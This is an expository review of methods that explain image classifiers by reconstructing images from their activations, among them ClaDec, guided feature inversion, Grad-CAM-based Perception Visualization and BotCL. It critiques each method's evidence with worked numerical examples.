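### Sandals and handbags

Fashion-MNIST is a collection of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing, shoes and bags in ten classes. In their 2020 paper, Schneider and Vlachos decoded several of these pictures that a small VGG had misclassified, including one of a sandal. By the third-last layer, the sandal's dark holes had disappeared from the reconstruction, which looked like a sneaker, while the reference still showed a sandal. They also decoded a correctly classified sandal, and its holes were still there at the same layer.

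The second sandal makes this explanation stronger than the three images alone would. The same decoder drew holes for one sandal and not the other, so the difference must come from the activations. The classifier's layers represented the two sandals differently in a way that matches the labels they received. The missing holes may still have been a side effect of the error rather than its cause.

The handbags show how easily a viewer can infer too much from a comparison. Schneider and Vlachos decoded them from the last layer, which has one score for each of the ten classes. The reference autoencoder kept the grey tones of the bags but not their detailed textures. The classifier's reconstructions lost both and showed bags of a standard shape. Schneider and Vlachos conclude that the classifier does not rely on grey tones and uses "prototypical shapes".

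The missing texture is not evidence about the classifier, because the reference lost it too. The grey tones do pass the rule, so the classifier's last layer probably did not retain them. But an earlier layer could still have used a bag's grey tone to raise the score for "bag", leaving the last layer with the score but not the tone. Similarly, if someone adds 3 and 7 and passes on only the 10, nobody can recover either number from it, although both affected the result. Making the original bag lighter or darker and measuring the score would show whether the classifier used its tone.

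The standard shape is also weak evidence that the classifier compared the bag with a stored prototype. Ten class scores contain little information about an individual bag, so a decoder trained with squared error will draw roughly the average of the training bags with similar scores. It would do this even if the earlier layers represented the exact outline of every bag. The reconstruction suggests that the last layer mostly retained the class.

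Schneider and Vlachos compared their reconstructions with the 15 prototypes that a classifier learns during training and uses to classify. Neither set of images showed textures or stripes. But the learned prototypes were less typical than the name implies. A 7 had several odd marks, and a handbag had a shorter handle than the average of about 100 bags they inspected. ClaDec produces a separate "prototypical" bag for each input, and these bags look more like averages.

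Schneider and Vlachos also subtract the two reconstructions and colour the result red where the reference is brighter and green where the classifier's reconstruction is brighter. The colours don't stand for relevance, although the result looks like a saliency map. If the classifier's reconstruction turns a white patch and a black patch into the same grey, the first is red and the second green, even though the layer lost the tone in both.

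### The palm tree

One photograph in the CIFAR-100 dataset shows a palm tree on a white beach, with some sea and a blue sky. Schneider and Vlachos used a decoder to reconstruct it from several layers of a ResNet. The branches point upwards in the photograph, but in the reconstructions from the second- and third-last layers they hang down, as they do on a more typical palm. In the reconstruction from the last layer, the sky is still blue but greenery has replaced the beach. Grad-CAM highlights the treetop in the photograph.

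The reference for the last layer lacks detail but looks fairly similar to the photograph. The loss of the beach therefore satisfies the rule, and the 100 class scores probably did not retain the beach. Schneider and Vlachos also take this as a hint that the sand and sea did not move the classifier towards a beach scene. This is plausible, but as with the grey tones, the beach could have affected the scores without being recoverable from them.

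The blue sky in the reconstruction may come from information the layer retained, or the decoder may have added it because palm trees in the training photographs usually stand against a blue sky. Reconstructing a photograph of a palm tree against an orange sky would distinguish these explanations, as the blue apple did for AlexNet.

Schneider and Vlachos repeated the experiment with a VGG. The two reference autoencoders gave similar pictures, but the reconstructions from the two classifiers differed in the ground and the shape of the treetop. That difference therefore probably reflects what the classifiers retained more than a general weakness of the decoders. Both classifiers' reconstructions kept the blue sky, which is consistent with either explanation of the sky.

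Another photograph, of a Black girl whom the classifier mislabelled, shows how misleading a decoder's averages could be. In the reconstructions, her hair loses its fluffiness between the fourth- and third-last layers, her skin colour changes between the third- and second-last, and the last layer's image shows a white woman. Schneider and Vlachos note that the hair in the reconstruction is more common in the training data, and conclude that the classifier does not learn to use less common looks, such as fluffy hair, as a criterion. But a decoder would also draw the most common hair and skin colour if the activations did not specify them. In that case, the last image would show what was most common in the decoder's training data, and it would be a mistake to conclude from it that the classifier had represented the girl as white.

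### Adding a classification loss

Schneider and Vlachos were concerned that ClaDec's reconstructions might reflect the input images more than the classifier. They therefore added a second term to the decoder's training, which passes the reconstruction back through the classifier and penalises a wrong label:

$$(1-\alpha)\sum_i \big(X_i-\hat{X}_{E,i}\big)^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\mathrm{Loss}\big(C(\hat{X}_E),\,Y\big).$$

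$C$ is the whole frozen classifier and $Y$ is the image's true class. The loss is small when $C$ gives $Y$ a high probability. $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\alpha = 0$ this is the original method, and at $\alpha = 1$ the decoder no longer has to match the original image's pixels.

Schneider and Vlachos measured the effect in two ways. They used reconstruction error as a proxy for comprehensibility, assuming that people understand images more easily when they resemble the originals. They used evaluation accuracy, the accuracy of a new classifier trained only on the reconstructions, as a proxy for fidelity. The VGG results come from the last convolutional layer of a classifier for Fashion-MNIST.

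| α | VGG: error | VGG: evaluation accuracy | ResNet: error | ResNet: evaluation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.49 | 0.882 | 12.2 | 0.898 |
| 0.9 | 8.35 | 0.901 | 13.3 | 0.909 |
| 0.99 | not reported | not reported | 19.0 | 0.911 |
| 0.999 | 25.4 | 0.903 | 34.5 | 0.911 |
| 1 | 285.5 | 0.903 | 416.5 | 0.912 |

For the VGG, going from 0 to 0.9 raises the error by about 11% and the accuracy by 1.9 percentage points. Going on to 1 multiplies the error by 34 and adds only 0.2 points, which is within the variation between training runs. At $\alpha = 1$ the images are unrecognisable, while at 0.999 a person can still make out the shapes. (The 2020 paper has the same VGG figures with the values of $\alpha$ in reverse, and the later version corrects this.)

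A weight of 0.001 on the pixels is enough to keep an image recognisable because the squared error adds up over 1,024 pixels and is much larger than the classification loss. At $\alpha = 0.9$, the VGG's pixel term is 0.1 × 8.35 = 0.835, and the reported total is 0.84, so the classification term must have been almost zero. Schneider and Vlachos list a classification loss of 0.75 for this setting, but that would bring the total to about 1.5, so the two figures can't both be right. $\alpha$ is therefore not the share of the image that comes from the classifier, and the same value could have quite different effects on larger pictures.

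Schneider and Vlachos write that reconstructions with a larger $\alpha$ are more truthful to the classifier. As $\alpha$ rises, the handles of the reconstructed handbags become more alike, and they take this as a sign that the network has learned a prototype. They think that where a reconstruction stays close to the original, the original matches the prototype.

There is a less flattering explanation. The classification loss rewards any mark that raises the probability of the true class, whether or not the input contained it. Suppose that the original is a bag without a handle, and that drawing a handle would add 1 to the squared error. Suppose also that the classifier gives "bag" a probability of 0.6 without the handle and 0.95 with it. If the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, as is usual, it is about 0.51 without the handle and 0.05 with it. At $\alpha = 0.9$, the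 two drawings cost

$$\text{no handle: } 0.1\times 0 + 0.9\times 0.51 \approx 0.46, \qquad \text{handle: } 0.1\times 1 + 0.9\times 0.05 \approx 0.15.$$

The decoder achieves a lower loss by drawing a handle that was never there. At $\alpha = 0$, however, drawing the handle adds 1 to the loss and leaving it out adds nothing, so the decoder leaves it out. It switches to drawing the handle at an $\alpha$ of about 0.69. The invented handle does show that the classifier responds to handles in general, but that can't be why the classifier labelled this particular bag correctly.

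The added loss also causes a problem when the classifier makes a mistake, because $Y$ is the true class, not the label the classifier chose. When the decoder trains on a 9 that the classifier misclassifies as a 7, the loss rewards a reconstruction that the classifier would label 9. The decoder can produce one only if the activations still contain some sign that the digit was a 9. To the extent that they do, the loss will tend to make the reconstruction look more like a 9 and hide the error the user wanted to understand. Training with the classifier's label in place of $Y$ would avoid this.

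An experiment on image privacy shows that a classification loss can move images far from anything other systems recognise. In *Variational Feature Compression for Model-Specific Representations*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) wanted to turn pictures into versions that only one chosen classifier could label, so that nobody could reuse them with another. They trained an encoder and a decoder on the chosen classifier's loss and a penalty that limits how much information the code contains, without using pixel error. This resembles ClaDec at $\alpha = 1$, except that ClaDec's encoder stays frozen.

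Guo and colleagues used four classifiers for CIFAR-100, which labelled between 77% and 88% of the original images correctly. They chose each classifier in turn. The chosen classifier labelled 67% to 71% of the new images correctly, while the others averaged about 1%, no better than guessing among 100 classes. The new images clearly contained evidence of the class, but only the chosen classifier responded to it. Guo and colleagues describe these images as surrogates for one classifier's decision rule more than faithful versions of the originals.

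Evaluation accuracy can't detect this problem, because it is measured with a new classifier that trains on the reconstructions and can learn whatever code they contain. Guo and colleagues did not test classifiers trained on their altered images, but they expect that such classifiers might recover some of the accuracy. ClaDec's results at $\alpha = 1$ fit this expectation well, since the new classifier reaches 90.3% on images that mean nothing to a person. A high evaluation accuracy shows that the reconstructions contain information about the class, but not what the original classifier based its decision on.

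### Costs and difficult images

ClaDec needs access to the classifier's activations and a set of images similar to those the classifier trained on. The basic version does not need labels, but the added loss needs both labels and the classifier's gradients. Schneider and Vlachos estimate that explaining takes roughly as much computation as training the classifier, whereas Grad-CAM needs no preparation. This hardly matters for a small classifier, but following one decision through five layers requires first training five decoders and five reference autoencoders.

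Complex images are a more serious difficulty. The reference error for the VGG's last layer was less than a tenth of the error from the classifier's activations on MNIST (0.028 against 0.374), but three quarters of it on CIFAR-100 (0.12 against 0.16). Because the reference is poor on CIFAR-100, the rule excludes more of the visible differences, and only coarse ones, such as changes in shape and colour, are easy to identify. The classifiers were also much less accurate on CIFAR-100, at a little over 45% in the weaker cases, compared with more than 99% on MNIST. Schneider and Vlachos conclude that their explanations work better for classifiers that perform well. This makes the explanations less useful for finding out why a classifier performs badly.

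They suggest altering the training images to add variety, or starting from an autoencoder already trained on other data. Later researchers have mostly used larger decoders and more photographs. Allakhverdov and colleagues trained their decoders on 115,000 everyday photographs and applied them to frozen image encoders with inputs of up to 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. They compare encoders with each other rather than using a reference autoencoder, reasoning that the decoder's small distortions affect all the reconstructions equally. This shows which of two encoders retains more information, but it helps less with explaining a single decision by a single classifier.

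Allakhverdov and colleagues also warn that a decoder may produce implausible images from activations unlike those in its training data. This matters especially for explaining errors, because the images a good classifier gets wrong are often unusual. *One Layer Is Enough* (2025), which uses frozen encoders to generate images, trains its decoder on activations with random noise added, which should make the decoder less sensitive to unfamiliar activations. The noise could also make explanations worse, because a decoder that learns to ignore small differences in the activations may ignore the one that made the classifier read a 9 as a 7.

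## How are reconstructions guided to the relevant pixels?

In *Towards Explanation of DNN-based Prediction with Guided Feature Inversion*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2018) showed the classifier VGG-19 a photograph of an elephant and a zebra. VGG-19 assigned a probability of 95.3% to "African elephant" and only 0.2% to "zebra". A decoder trained on one of its convolutional layers would probably reconstruct both animals, because such layers retain most of a picture. The reconstruction would also be the same whichever label the viewer wanted to understand, because it depends only on $L(X)$, which is the same for every class.

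A method needs a signal that varies with the label, such as the class score or its gradients, to single out the content behind one label. Researchers have used these signals to choose which pixels to show and to train the decoder.

### Optimising a mask

Du and colleagues started from Mahendran and Vedaldi's search for an image $X^*$ with the same activations as the photograph $X$. They compared activations at the last pooling layer because the fully connected layers after it lose the positions of objects. They found that a map of how well the search restored each pixel, measured by the relative difference $(X - X^*)/X$, was too noisy to identify the important pixels, because neighbouring pixels with similar colour and texture could get very different scores.

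This is not surprising, because the search only has to match the activations, not each pixel's original value. Dividing by the original brightness also exaggerates errors in dark areas. An error of 0.05 gives a score of 1 for a pixel of brightness 0.05 but only about 0.06 for one of brightness 0.9.

Guided feature inversion keeps the original pixels and searches for a mask $m$ instead, with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The mask mixes the photograph with a neutral background $P$:

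$$\Phi(X, m) = X \odot m + P \odot (1 - m),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. A pixel with a mask value of 1 shows the photograph, and one with 0 shows the background. Du and colleagues considered a uniform grey, random noise and a blurred copy of the photograph as backgrounds, and used the blurred copy in their experiments. The search then minimises

$$\lVert L(\Phi(X,m)) - L(X)\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} m_i,$$

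where $d$ is the number of pixels. The first term measures how far the mixed image's activations are from the original's. It would be zero for a mask that showed everything, so the second term charges for the area shown.

Suppose a dog fills 20% of a picture. Hiding the dog adds 5 to the mismatch, and hiding everything else adds 0.3. The loss is the mismatch plus $\alpha$ times the fraction of the picture shown. With $\alpha = 1$, the loss is 1 for showing the whole picture, 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 for showing only the dog, and 5.3 for showing nothing, so the best of these masks shows only the dog. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the loss is 0.1 for the whole picture and 0.32 for the dog alone, so the best mask shows everything. The classifier and the picture are the same in both cases, so the size of the mask depends partly on the researcher's choice of $\alpha$.

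### Adding the class score

For the elephant and zebra photograph, this first mask covers both animals, because the layer's activations depend on both. Du and colleagues therefore adjust the mask in a second stage with a different loss:

$$-\,p_c(\Phi(X, m)) + \lambda\, p_c(\Phi(X, 1-m)) + \beta\,\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} m_i.$$

Here $p_c$ is the probability that the classifier gives to class $c$. The first term lowers the loss when the mask leaves enough pixels visible for the classifier to recognise $c$. The second term reverses the mask, so it raises the loss if the classifier can still recognise $c$ from the pixels that the mask left out.

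For "African elephant", the new mask highlights the elephant, especially its head and ears. For "zebra", it highlights the zebra, especially its striped body. Du and colleagues point out that people use the same features to tell the two animals apart.

The zebra mask is harder to interpret than it looks, because the classifier gave "zebra" a probability of only 0.2%. The mask shows which pixels would raise that probability if the rest were blurred. Blurring the elephant removes the evidence for the strongest competing class, and because the class probabilities add up to 1, the probability of "zebra" can then rise sharply. The mask therefore shows which pixels could support "zebra", but not why the classifier gave "elephant" a higher probability when both animals were visible.

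The second loss also drops the term that matched the activations. Optimization starts from the first stage's mask, but the loss doesn't penalize the masked image for producing quite different activations from the photograph. Using the class score connects the mask to a label but loosens its connection to what the layer represented.

Du and colleagues also tried their method on an adversarial example, an image with small changes chosen to fool the classifier. The classifier recognised the trailer truck in the original image with 95.8% confidence, but labelled the altered version "container ship" with 48.0% confidence. When they requested a mask for "trailer truck", it still covered the truck, which they took as a sign of robustness. However, they had supplied the correct label themselves. A user who wanted to know why the classifier chose "container ship" would need the mask for that label.

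### Building the mask from channels

A mask for a 224 × 224 pixel image has 50,176 values, and an optimiser can use that freedom badly. Du and colleagues warn that it may produce scattered patches with no recognisable object, because the mixed image is so unlike a photograph that the classifier no longer works properly on it. They therefore build the mask from the classifier's own activations:

$$m = \sum_i \omega_i A^i, \qquad \omega_i \ge 0.$$

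$A^i$ is the $i$-th channel of a late convolutional layer, meaning the grid of activations that one learned filter produces. In VGG-19, this layer has 512 channels, each a 14 × 14 grid, so the optimiser now has to choose only 512 weights, one per channel. The method rescales the weighted sum so that its minimum is 0 and its maximum is 1, and enlarges it to the size of the photograph.

Such masks are smooth and tend to follow objects, because late channels often respond to things like faces. They are also too coarse to isolate a detail as thin as the gap in the misread 9, because each grid cell corresponds to 16 × 16 pixels. The results also depend on which channels are available. AlexNet's masks included some background that the VGG-19 and ResNet-18 masks left out, possibly because AlexNet provided only half as many channels.

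This version penalises the sum of the weights instead of the mask's area. Halving every weight halves the penalty, but the rescaling then restores the same mask, so the penalty no longer penalises area. The mask's size depends instead on the rest of the loss, the shapes the channels can form and the number of optimisation steps, which is 10 in the first stage and 70 in the second.

Guided feature inversion doesn't train a decoder. Its output combines only the photograph and a blurred copy of it, so it can't add a green lawn or a missing handle from a learned image prior. But it also can't show that the classifier's features represent something different from what was in the photograph. A mask for the misclassified 9 might highlight the loop, but the viewer would see the loop as it was in the original.

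The mask may also leave out evidence that the classifier used. In a photograph of several cars, the first-stage mask mostly highlights the one in the centre, which Du and colleagues say is enough for the classification. The other cars might still have raised the score, but a method that searches for a small sufficient region is unlikely to include them if one car is enough.

### Masks of a few per cent

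In *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation*, Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025) developed a similar approach that can produce much smaller masks. They train a small autoencoder that outputs a mask rather than a reconstruction. Its loss compares the original and masked images at five layers of ResNet-18, as well as their class probabilities and top labels. The loss also penalises the mask's area, ragged edges and values between 0 and 1.

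They also replace the hidden pixels with random noise during training and penalise any change of label. This makes the mask less dependent on a particular background. A blurred background, for example, still contains the photograph's colours, so a mask could leave out a region whose colour the classifier needs because the blur would still supply that colour.

For a photograph of an Entlebucher, a Swiss breed of dog, the mask kept about 5% of the pixels. For an otter it kept about 2%, mostly on the face and fur. ResNet-18 mislabelled a wooden toilet seat as a paintbrush, and the mask kept almost only the decorative print on the seat. This is more useful to a developer than a mask of the whole seat, but it doesn't show why the print led to that label.

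In *EXP-CAM*, a longer paper, Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025) report that masking the photograph raised the classifier's confidence in the Entlebucher from 0.26 to 0.53. For a window shade, confidence rose from 0.22 to 0.78. They attribute the dog's increase to the removal of irrelevant background. But although the masked image keeps the label, the classifier's low confidence on the full photograph was also part of the decision to be explained, and the mask probably hid the pixels that caused it.

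The method trains a new mask network for each image, which takes seconds. The weights of the loss terms also vary, with the weight on area ranging from 5.3 to 80 across five examples in the paper. With only the activation-matching terms, the mask covered nearly the whole picture. In one example the mask included a dog's leash as well as the dog, which Suhail and colleagues interpret as a shortcut that the classifier learned from photographs of dogs on leashes. That may be right, but because the mask depends so much on the loss weights, it would be safer to cover the leash and measure whether the classifier's score for dog falls.

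### Choosing where to show a reconstruction

Perception Visualization, by Giulivi and colleagues, uses a decoder to reconstruct the whole image from the classifier's last convolutional layer. A Grad-CAM map for the label being explained determines which parts of it the viewer sees.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, compute the map from the channels of a late convolutional layer. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the activation of channel $k$ at position $(i,j)$ on a grid of $Z$ cells, and $S_c$ the score for class $c$. The method first averages the score's gradient over the grid to get one weight for each channel, then adds up the weighted channels:

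$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad M_c = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

A channel gets a large positive weight if increasing its activations would, on average, raise the class score. Setting negative weighted sums to zero removes regions that count against the class. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for "tiger cat" covers only the cat and the map for "boxer" only the dog. The maps are coarse, with 14 × 14 cells for VGG and AlexNet.

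Giulivi and colleagues scale the map to values $m_c$ between 0 and 1 and combine it with the reconstruction $\hat{X}$:

$$p_c = (1 - m_c) + m_c\,\hat{X}.$$

The viewer sees the reconstruction where $m_c$ is 1, white where it is 0, and a blend of the two in between. A dark reconstructed pixel with a value of 0.2 appears as 0.6 if its map value is 0.5, so pale areas may reflect low relevance rather than a pale object.

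The decoder was trained with three losses: the squared pixel error, a measure of structural similarity that accounts for brightness and contrast, and the squared difference between the classifier's activations for the original and for the reconstruction. The third loss is meant to stop the decoder from restoring the input even when the classifier has misclassified it. It can't fully prevent this, because a perfect copy would produce the same activations as the original and so minimise all three losses. When the decoder can't make a perfect copy, the third loss favours errors that leave the classifier's activations roughly unchanged.

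### The second chair

ResNet-50 correctly detected a chair in one photograph. The Grad-CAM map for "chair" covered the chair at the bottom of the picture and also a table, but the map alone doesn't explain why the table was highlighted. The Perception Visualization shows a second chair where the table was, and Giulivi and colleagues conclude that the network was "fooled" into detecting a chair there.

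This explanation fits both the map, which links the table's region to the "chair" score, and the reconstruction, which shows something like a chair there. But if the activations from that region were unclear, the decoder might have added the second chair because chairs often stand around tables in photographs. The real chair may also have influenced those activations, since each cell in a deep layer depends on a large part of the image. Covering the table and measuring the "chair" score again would show whether that region affected the score, but not whether the classifier had detected a chair in it.

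Giulivi and colleagues trained their decoder on PASCAL VOC, the collection of everyday photographs used to adapt the classifier. As a check, they trained another on 8,000 ImageNet photographs. In the four examples they show, the important features, such as parts that looked like a dog or a television, still appeared. This makes it less likely that the objects came from peculiarities of one training set. But both sets contain ordinary scenes, so both decoders could have learned that chairs and tables tend to appear together.

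### What Grad-CAM can get wrong

The label enters a Perception Visualization only through the map. For two labels $c$ and $c'$, the difference between the explanations is

$$p_c - p_{c'} = (m_c - m_{c'})(\hat{X} - 1).$$

If the maps for two labels are the same, so are the explanations. Perception Visualization therefore can't distinguish "cat" from "laundry basket" in the photograph where Grad-CAM couldn't. The reconstruction might still help if it contains an object that clearly looks like a cat, but that object would look the same under either label. Giulivi and colleagues mention class-dependent decoding as future work.

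Grad-CAM can also highlight the wrong place. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) attributes this to the averaging of gradients. For example, suppose a channel has two cells with activations 1 and 5, and the class score is twice the first activation. The gradients are 2 and 0, and their average is 1, so the Grad-CAM map is (1, 5). The map is brightest at the second cell, even though the score doesn't depend on it. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient instead gives (2, 0).

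This happens in trained networks as well. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (2024) tested a classifier built to ignore the lower part of its input, and Grad-CAM still highlighted objects there. In a Perception Visualization, this error could be more persuasive than in an ordinary saliency map, because the viewer would see a recognisable object in the highlighted region instead of a patch of colour. If Grad-CAM instead failed to highlight a relevant region, that part of the reconstruction would be hidden behind white.

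### Training a decoder on a classifier's gradients

In *What do Deep Networks Like to See?*, Palacio, Folz and colleagues (2018) put an autoencoder in front of the classifier, so that the classifier receives reconstructions instead of photographs. The autoencoder has its own encoder and takes no input from the classifier's layers. They first trained it to reproduce about 92 million photographs from Flickr. They then passed its reconstructions to the frozen classifier and used the gradients of the classification error to adjust the decoder.

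The idea is that this fine-tuning rewards the decoder only for keeping what the classifier needs. Palacio and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of the autoencoder for each of several classifiers, then tested every classifier on the reconstructions made for the others. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet validation images that each classifier labelled correctly.

| Images | AlexNet | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | Inception v3 |
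|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 55.0 | 71.4 | 74.0 | 77.1 |
| Reconstructions before fine-tuning | 51.9 | 67.6 | 71.2 | 74.4 |
| Fine-tuned for AlexNet | 56.1 | 1.0 | 9.3 | 53.8 |
| Fine-tuned for VGG16 | 53.6 | 71.6 | 73.0 | 74.0 |
| Fine-tuned for ResNet-50 | 49.7 | 7.1 | 74.9 | 72.5 |
| Fine-tuned for Inception v3 | 30.2 | 45.6 | 45.4 | 76.7 |

Before fine-tuning, the reconstructions differed very little from the photographs, but all four classifiers lost about 3 to 4 percentage points of accuracy on them. The autoencoder had evidently dropped details that the classifiers used because they contributed so little to the squared error. The main benefit of fine-tuning with the classifier's gradients is that it recovers this accuracy. Inception v3 regained nearly all of it, and the other three classifiers became more accurate on the reconstructions than on the photographs.

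The reconstructions also looked different for each classifier. Those for VGG16 changed least. AlexNet's had a pink tint, and Inception v3's lacked blue and looked yellowish-brown. The reconstructions for AlexNet and ResNet-50 had a fine checkerboard pattern all over. In those for ResNet-50 and Inception v3, dark areas were brighter and bright areas were darker.

### How much of the picture does a classifier use?

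Palacio and colleagues conclude that the classifiers use different amounts of the input, with VGG16 using the most. They write that a classifier like ResNet-50 can use 10% of the input or less. The 10% is a ratio of two accuracies, since VGG16 correctly labelled 71.4% of the original photographs but only 7.1% of the reconstructions made for ResNet-50. That ratio doesn't mean that ResNet-50 ignores nine tenths of a photograph.

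VGG16 may have failed because the reconstructions lacked information needed to identify the objects, or because they contained a pattern absent from its training data. The second explanation fits the table better. Inception v3 labelled 72.5% of the same reconstructions correctly, so most of that information was still there. On the reconstructions for AlexNet, Inception v3 reached 53.8% while VGG16 got 1.0%. To test this directly, researchers could add the same checkerboard or tint to the original photographs. If VGG16's accuracy collapsed on those too, missing information would not be the cause.

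The checkerboard may come from the classifiers' architecture more than from what they look for in an image. Some convolutional layers skip pixels as they move across the image, and gradients passing back through them can pick up a regular grid pattern. AlexNet would be especially prone to this because of the large steps in its first layer. Palacio and colleagues instead take the pattern as evidence that the relevant information is spread over the whole image.

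They also compared the original photographs with the reconstructions using normalised mutual information, which measures how well one image's pixel values predict the other's. The autoencoder preserved the most information before fine-tuning. Among the fine-tuned versions, the one for VGG16 preserved the most, followed by those for Inception v3, ResNet-50 and AlexNet. A follow-up, *Adversarial Defense based on Structure-to-Signal Autoencoders* (2018), also describes reconstructions that keep a classifier's accuracy while sharing less information with the originals. The decoder may have removed irrelevant content, but adding a tint or a checkerboard pattern would produce the same result.

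Some evidence suggests that the decoder does more than filter. AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet-50 were all slightly more accurate on their own fine-tuned reconstructions than on the photographs. They also handled random noise better when the fine-tuned autoencoder processed the noisy images first. Palacio and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder weakens distracting parts of the input. It may also strengthen signs of the class, much as ClaDec's classification loss could reward an invented handle. In either case, the autoencoder improves the classifier's performance, so the reconstruction is not a neutral record of what the classifier would have taken from the photograph.

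The fine-tuned decoder reflects a classifier's behaviour over many training images. To explain one decision, a viewer could compare the reconstructions from before and after fine-tuning, which would at least separate the effect of the classifier's gradients from that of the autoencoder's ordinary losses. But the comparison wouldn't be specific to one label, so it would produce the same image for both the elephant and the zebra.

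### Weighting channels by class

A more recent approach brings in the class through the classifier's last layer. In many convolutional classifiers, the score for a class is a weighted sum of channel averages, $S_c = \sum_i w_i^{(c)} h_i$, where $h_i$ is the average activation of channel $i$. Shu (2026), in *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, makes an image $V_i$ for each channel and adds these images using the same class weights:

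$$\hat{X}^{(c)} = \sum_i w_i^{(c)} V_i.$$

To make $V_i$, Shu sends the channel's activations backwards through the frozen classifier, using the classifier's derivatives at the given photograph. Small corrections between stages normalise the signal. Training adjusts only the scales and offsets of these corrections, to make the combined channel images resemble the photographs.

Shu tested four convolutional classifiers on photographs of birds and pets. The channels with positive weights and those with negative weights each produced an image of both the animal and the background. When Shu added the two images, the result concentrated on the animal. For example, if one channel's image has a brightness of 1 in the background and 3 on a bird, and another's has 1 in both places, then weights of +1 and −1 give a sum of 0 in the background and 2 on the bird. Shu argues that a similar cancellation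 happens across all the channels because they share most of their scene content. A vision transformer tested on the pet photographs did not show this effect.

The sum is not an exact breakdown of the class score, because normalisation removes each channel's overall strength. A channel that barely responded to the photograph can therefore contribute as much to the image as one that responded strongly. In the score, $h_i$ would make the weakly responding channel's contribution much smaller.

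Shu checked whether the channel images relate to the classifier's behaviour. Using one photograph of a Birman cat, Shu ranked the channels by how much of their image's energy fell on the cat's tail, then removed 70% of them in different orders and tested the classifier on other Birmans. The probability of "Birman" was 0.61 when Shu removed the channels most concentrated on the tail first, 0.83 in random order and 0.88 in the reverse order. The location of a channel's content was therefore somewhat informative about its influence, at least for this breed and body part.

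Shu (2026), in *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion*, selects groups of features by their effect on the current prediction, makes an image of each group, and then tests the features' influence by intervening on them inside the classifier. Intervening on the groups selected as most supportive reduced the prediction's margin more than intervening on random groups of the same size, in all 48 combinations of model, layer and group size. This test does not use the images, and Shu states that being able to decode something does not establish that the model uses it.

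Both of Shu's methods use the photograph to compute the derivatives that carry the signal backwards, so content from the photograph can also enter the resulting image through those derivatives. In the later paper's control experiment, Shu used the derivatives from a different photograph, and the result changed to follow that photograph's computation. Some of the visible structure may therefore come from the photograph's effect on the derivatives, even if the selected features alone would not determine it.

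## What does decoding part of a representation show?

Decoding a whole layer shows what can be recovered from all its activations together. To find out what a few of them contribute, researchers remove or change part of the representation, or keep only that part, then decode the result and compare it with the reconstruction from the full layer. If setting ten activations to zero makes the handle of a bag disappear from the reconstruction, those ten seem to encode the handle.

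The classifier's decision may not depend on them, though. Let $h$ be the layer representation, $h'$ the edited version, $D$ the decoder and $g$ the rest of the classifier after that layer. The edit changes the picture from $D(h)$ to $D(h')$ and the classifier's output from $g(h)$ to $g(h')$. $D$ and $g$ have different weights, so an edit can change the picture without changing the classifier's output. Suppose two activations, $a$ and $b$, both equal 1 when a stroke is present. The decoder draws the stroke with darkness $0.5a + 0.5b$, while the class score depends only on $b$. Setting $a$ to zero halves the stroke's darkness but leaves the score unchanged.

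A change in the decoded picture shows only how the decoder responds to the edit. A claim that part of a representation influenced a decision therefore requires $g(h')$ to differ from $g(h)$.

### Removing a stroke from a 9

In *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) designed BotCL, a classifier that reduces each image to a short list of concepts (20 for MNIST digits). It learns these concepts during training, without anyone specifying them.

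A convolutional network first turns the image into a grid of features. For each concept $k$, BotCL compares a learned vector with every grid cell and gives each cell $m$ an attention value $a_{km}$ between 0 and 1. The concept's activation is

$$t_k = \tanh\Big(\sum_m a_{km}\Big),$$

which is near 0 if the concept appears nowhere and approaches 1 as the attention adds up. The 20 activations then go to two places. A single layer of weights $W$ computes the class scores, $\hat{y} = Wt$, and a decoder redraws the digit from $t$ alone.

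All of these parts train together on a loss that combines the classification error with 0.1 times the squared reconstruction error and three further terms. One pushes the activations towards 0 or 1, another makes each concept look similar across images, and the last makes the concepts differ from each other. The reconstruction error therefore partly shapes BotCL's concepts, whereas ClaDec's decoder is trained on a classifier that is already fixed. BotCL also can't explain an existing classifier, because it replaces the classifier.

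Among the five concepts that were active most often, a 9 and a 0 shared three. The 9 also had a concept at the lower end of its vertical stroke. When Wang and colleagues set that concept to zero and decoded the others, the picture looked like a 0. In a 7, they removed a concept that seemed to represent the absence of a loop. A loop then formed at the top, which made the digit look more like a 9.

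Removing a concept differs from erasing part of the drawing, as the 7 shows. Without the stroke concept, the 9's remaining activations probably resemble those of a typical 0, so the decoder draws a 0.

Wang and colleagues present these changed pictures as a way to see what each concept contributes to inference. In the classifier, concept $k$ contributes exactly $W_{ck}t_k$ to the score of class $c$, so removing it lowers the score by that amount. Suppose that the stroke concept adds 3 to the score for "9" and subtracts 1 from the score for "0", and that the other concepts contribute 5 to "9" and 6 to "0". Removing the stroke changes the scores from 8 and 5 to 5 and 6, so the label changes from "9" to "0". If the other concepts contributed 7 to "9" instead of 5, the label would still be "9" after the removal, by 7 to 6. The decoder would draw the same 0 in both cases, because it doesn't use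 $W$.

The decoder works for digits because their parts appear in predictable places. BotCL with a decoder labelled 98.3% of MNIST digits correctly, compared with 98.8% for an ordinary classifier. The gap was wider for photographs of 200 bird species (69.3% compared with 73.1%) and synthetic pictures of shapes (78.5% compared with 99.9%). A list of concepts doesn't specify where everything in a photograph belongs, so training BotCL to redraw the photograph from that list makes its classifications less accurate.

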